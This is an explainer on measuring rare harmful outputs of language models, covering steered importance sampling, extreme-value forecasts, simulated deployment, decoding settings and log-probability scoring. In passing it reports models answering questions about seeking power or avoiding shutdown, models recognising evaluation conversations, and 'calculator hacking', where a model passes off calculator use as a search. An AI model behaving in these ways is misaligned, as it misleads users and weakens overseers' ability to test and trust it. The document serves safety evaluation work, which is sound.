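Branch tokens are another difficulty, as in Karan and Du's method. Few cuts fall early enough to change the first token, and when one does, the new ending rarely scores as high as the one it replaces. If the first token determines whether a model refuses, every run could produce only refusals for a long time. The runs would give similar results, and the usual checks might not reveal that they had missed the harmful replies.

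### Steering a model toward failures

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a method that works with yes-or-no labels. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful answers by changing its activations, then sample replies from the copy. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered copy, and count harmless replies as zero. The average over all replies is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. If 500 of 1,000 steered replies are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate is one in 10,000.

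Small per-token differences accumulate in these weights because the logarithm of a weight is a sum over tokens. The number of samples needed grows roughly as e raised to the KL divergence between the ideal sampling distribution, which contains only harmful replies in their original proportions, and the steered copy. A difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which would require about 22,000 samples. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, plain sampling might need fewer. If only the first 20 tokens differ, the total is 1 nat. Angell and colleagues therefore have the steered copy write only the opening and the original model finish the reply. This should work best when the opening largely determines whether the reply is harmful.

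They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Estimates from 1,000 steered replies generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and 500 steered replies were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. However, the comparison left out requests that got no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary replies, so it cannot confirm the lowest estimates, some as low as five in a trillion.

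A precise estimate for one wording of a request may also be far off for another. When Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each request 25 times, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the risk across many requests as well as for each one.

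The steering method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the weights. The researchers used it on ten open and two frontier models to estimate how often replies consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

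Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to concentrate on the inputs that cause most failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small share of the possible inputs caused most of the errors, and concentrating on them reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. A computer can check the answers to these problems, so the method avoids the judge errors that complicate studies of harmful replies.

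### Extrapolating to requests not yet seen

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked how risky the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than its developers tested. Even if every test reply is safe, some requests have a higher probability p of eliciting an unsafe reply than others, and the highest values of p help estimate how high p would get in a larger set of requests.

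The researchers converted each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. One request in n should then have a score above −(ln n + b)/a.

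According to the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the worst request's barrier, −ln p, by the same factor. Suppose the barrier exceeds 20 nats for all but one request in 100 and 16 nats for all but one in 1,000. The factor is then 0.8, which gives the next three rows of the table.

| Riskiest request in | Barrier in nats | Chance of the behavior per reply |
|---|---|---|
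| 100 | 20.0 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 | 16.0 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.2 | 1 in 3,600 |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures, but could already estimate from the barriers how the risk will grow.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme-value theory allows three shapes for the tail, and Jones and colleagues chose one, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test set.

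### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used 100,000 generated requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the corresponding base models. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which extrapolates from the mean and spread of all the scores instead of the ten highest.

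| Measure | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the riskiest request | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the share of requests above a risk threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Typical error for the chance of any failure, from 1,000 requests | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The extreme-value fit was much better, and it was less likely to make a model look too safe. But a factor of 50 is still a large error when deciding whether to release a model. The errors were also uneven. For the riskiest request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

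In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a keyword within it. One pass through the model gives this probability exactly, but it leaves out replies that give the same information in different words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and looked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. The estimate for the riskiest request was typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but the probabilities in this test were much higher, which left less room for large errors.

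To test ordinary use, the researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts for roles in areas such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. But a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does when it acts freely.

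All these forecasts depend on test requests and deployment requests coming from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous type, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. The highest scores in the test set then come from other kinds of prompt and provide no information about the dangerous type. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, but a developer would still need test prompts that represent actual use. The assumption also fails when attackers adapt their requests to the model.

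Extrapolating over a long range adds uncertainty. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Under the barrier model of repeated attempts, a power law fitted to early data becomes too optimistic later. If a line is fitted to ten scores, the real trend could likewise bend away from it outside the tested range.

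Angell and colleagues combined their method with extreme-value theory, replacing the fixed sentence with their estimates of the chance of any harmful reply. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to accurately forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice as large and contained other paraphrases of the same requests.

### Replaying real conversations

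Developers can get representative requests from earlier use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes anonymized ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. After release, the same graders measure the actual rates.

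OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, and its median error was a factor of 1.5. That is much smaller than the errors in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but the task was easier because these behaviors were common enough to count. For GPT-5.4, assuming each behavior would stay as common as in the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the closer estimate for eight.

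Realistic conversations also made it harder for the model to recognize a test. When asked whether a conversation came from an evaluation, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

This is plain sampling, so it can miss behaviors that are rare relative to the sample size. Williams and colleagues worked out which new kinds of misbehavior their audit could be expected to find, assuming it would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies. A behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is at most 0.5%. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling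 dangerous contexts more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is the same idea as tilting.

### Matching the deployed settings

Suppose a developer plans to run a fine-tuned health assistant at a temperature of T = 0.7 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95. On some prompts, the first token commits the model to either careful or harmful advice, and at T = 1 the harmful opening has a probability of 1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces this probability to 0.14%, and the cutoff then removes the harmful opening. An evaluator who tested at T = 1 without a cutoff would measure a rate of 1%, although users would never see harmful advice on these prompts.

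Testing at the deployed settings gives the right answer here, but it does not show how close the model is to failing. If further fine-tuning raised the harmful opening's probability at T = 1 from 1% to 11%, the deployed rate would remain zero. At 12%, the opening would pass the cutoff and the deployed rate would jump to 5.5%. Testing at the deployed settings also does not measure how the model behaves for customers who choose their own settings.

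The OpenAI study contains a real example of a mismatch. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues suspect that most such errors arose because their sampling software differed from the software used in production, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been perfectly realistic. These figures don't measure the effect of temperature, because the environment includes tools as well as sampling.

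Evaluators cannot use a rule of thumb to adjust measured failure rates for temperature after testing, because the effect varies by model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that failure rates stayed broadly stable across temperatures for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell as temperature rose for GPT-OSS 20B.

### Greedy decoding as a separate measurement

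With greedy decoding, the health assistant would produce the harmful opening only if that opening's probability exceeded 50%. Angell and colleagues show how much greedy decoding can miss. The table gives the share of their 313 requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy reply | At least one of 10,000 replies at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
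| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could explain part of the difference, since even one false flag per 10,000 harmless replies would affect about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo shows that the judge made far fewer errors than that on Olmo's replies, but the judge's error rate may differ between models.

Greedy decoding is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, because it shows where the most probable reply has changed with little sampling noise. It doesn't measure how often a behavior appears in sampled replies, so evaluators should report its results separately from the sampled rate.

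### Prompts, samples and attempts

With a budget of 10,000 replies, the developer of the health assistant could use 10,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts ten times each. The first option measures the average rate at least as precisely. If 20% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the standard error of the measured average is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 prompts and 1.3 points with 1,000, because repeating a prompt adds no information about the others.

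A developer needs several samples per prompt to learn whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts. Even ten samples reveal little about a single prompt, because if none of the ten replies fails, the 95% upper limit on that prompt's failure rate is still 26%. A sensible compromise is to sample each prompt a few times and then draw many more replies to the prompts that seem closest to failing. The developer must exclude the extra replies from the overall average failure rate, or it will be too high.

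Evaluators should report the one-shot rate and the best-of-K rate separately, because nobody can calculate one from the other without knowing how much prompts differ. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about OpenAI's model, gives both rates for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. Therefore, either repeated attempts at a task tend to fail in the same way, or the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, as harmful requests also can.

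The one-shot rate misses requests that fail only occasionally. The best-of-K rate catches more of them, but it depends on K and magnifies the judge's errors. Neither covers an attacker who changes the request after reading each reply.

### Scoring fixed replies

Log-probabilities can reveal a shift before any sampled reply does. If fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful advice from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-odds rise by 6.9 nats, but an evaluator who samples 10,000 replies will almost certainly see no failures before or after. The evaluator can instead calculate the log-probability of a fixed harmful reply under both versions of the model, with one pass through each and no sampling. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues show that such scores can help estimate risk even when no test reply fails.

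For the health assistant, the developer could write a harmful and a sound reply of similar length to each test prompt, then take the harmful reply's gain in total log-probability from fine-tuning and subtract the sound reply's gain. This removes the general rise in the probability of such text that even harmless fine-tuning caused in Nadaf's experiment.

The developer should also examine the opening tokens separately, because averaging over the whole reply can obscure a shift there. Scoring the later tokens after a harmful opening shows what the model would do following that unlikely start. A shift at the opening suggests branching, and a small shift in the same direction at most positions suggests accumulation.

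These scores are better for warning that a behavior is becoming more likely than for predicting how often it will occur. They cover only the replies that the developer wrote, and a model may learn to give harmful advice in other words. For Haseeb and Tahir's models, multiplying the shift per token by the length of a reply greatly overstated the change in behavior. It is also uncertain how long before failures appear the log-probabilities would change during training. Jones and colleagues tested whether scores on a few requests predict the risk from many, not whether the scores rise before failures appear. Outside evaluators can use the method only if the developer provides log-probabilities.

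### Testing again after every change

A test result applies to one combination of weights, prompt and sampling software, so the developer should repeat the evaluation after each fine-tuning run, compression or change of sampler. No single measurement detects every kind of change.

| Change | Greedy reply | Sampled replies | Log-probability of fixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful opening becomes ten times as likely but remains rare | No change | Visible with enough samples | Visible at the opening |
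| Harmful advice becomes common in wording the test replies do not contain | Visible if it becomes the most probable reply | Visible | Possibly no change |
| The operator raises the temperature | No change | May change | No change |
| Compression shifts many tokens in random directions | May change | May change | Little change on average |

A developer with limited time could score the fixed replies first, which takes little compute, and draw more samples if the log-odds have moved. This shortcut doesn't work after a sampler change, because the model's own probabilities stay the same, so the developer has to sample again.

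Repeating the same test can also miss a change that appears only in certain contexts, such as the coding prompts in *Conditional misalignment*, so after fine-tuning, the developer should add prompts that resemble the training data. Paraphrases are also useful, because wording had a large effect on Angell and colleagues' results.

### Reading published results

Readers can use a test's published sample size to calculate how common a failure could be without appearing in the test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. If a type of failure appeared in none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be about one in 18,000 tasks.

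Futurum Group also reports that the new model produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether chance could explain this difference depends on the counts. In equally large samples, it could easily explain a difference between 10 and 20 warnings, but hardly one between 100 and 200.

A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. OpenAI wrote in the change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also says it does not expect its simulations of ChatGPT use to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

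To compare such results, readers need the temperature, any top-k or top-p cutoff, the number of prompts, the number of replies per prompt and the definition of a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports three failure rates, each using a different definition. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the next adds other replies that fail to refuse, and the broadest also includes gibberish.
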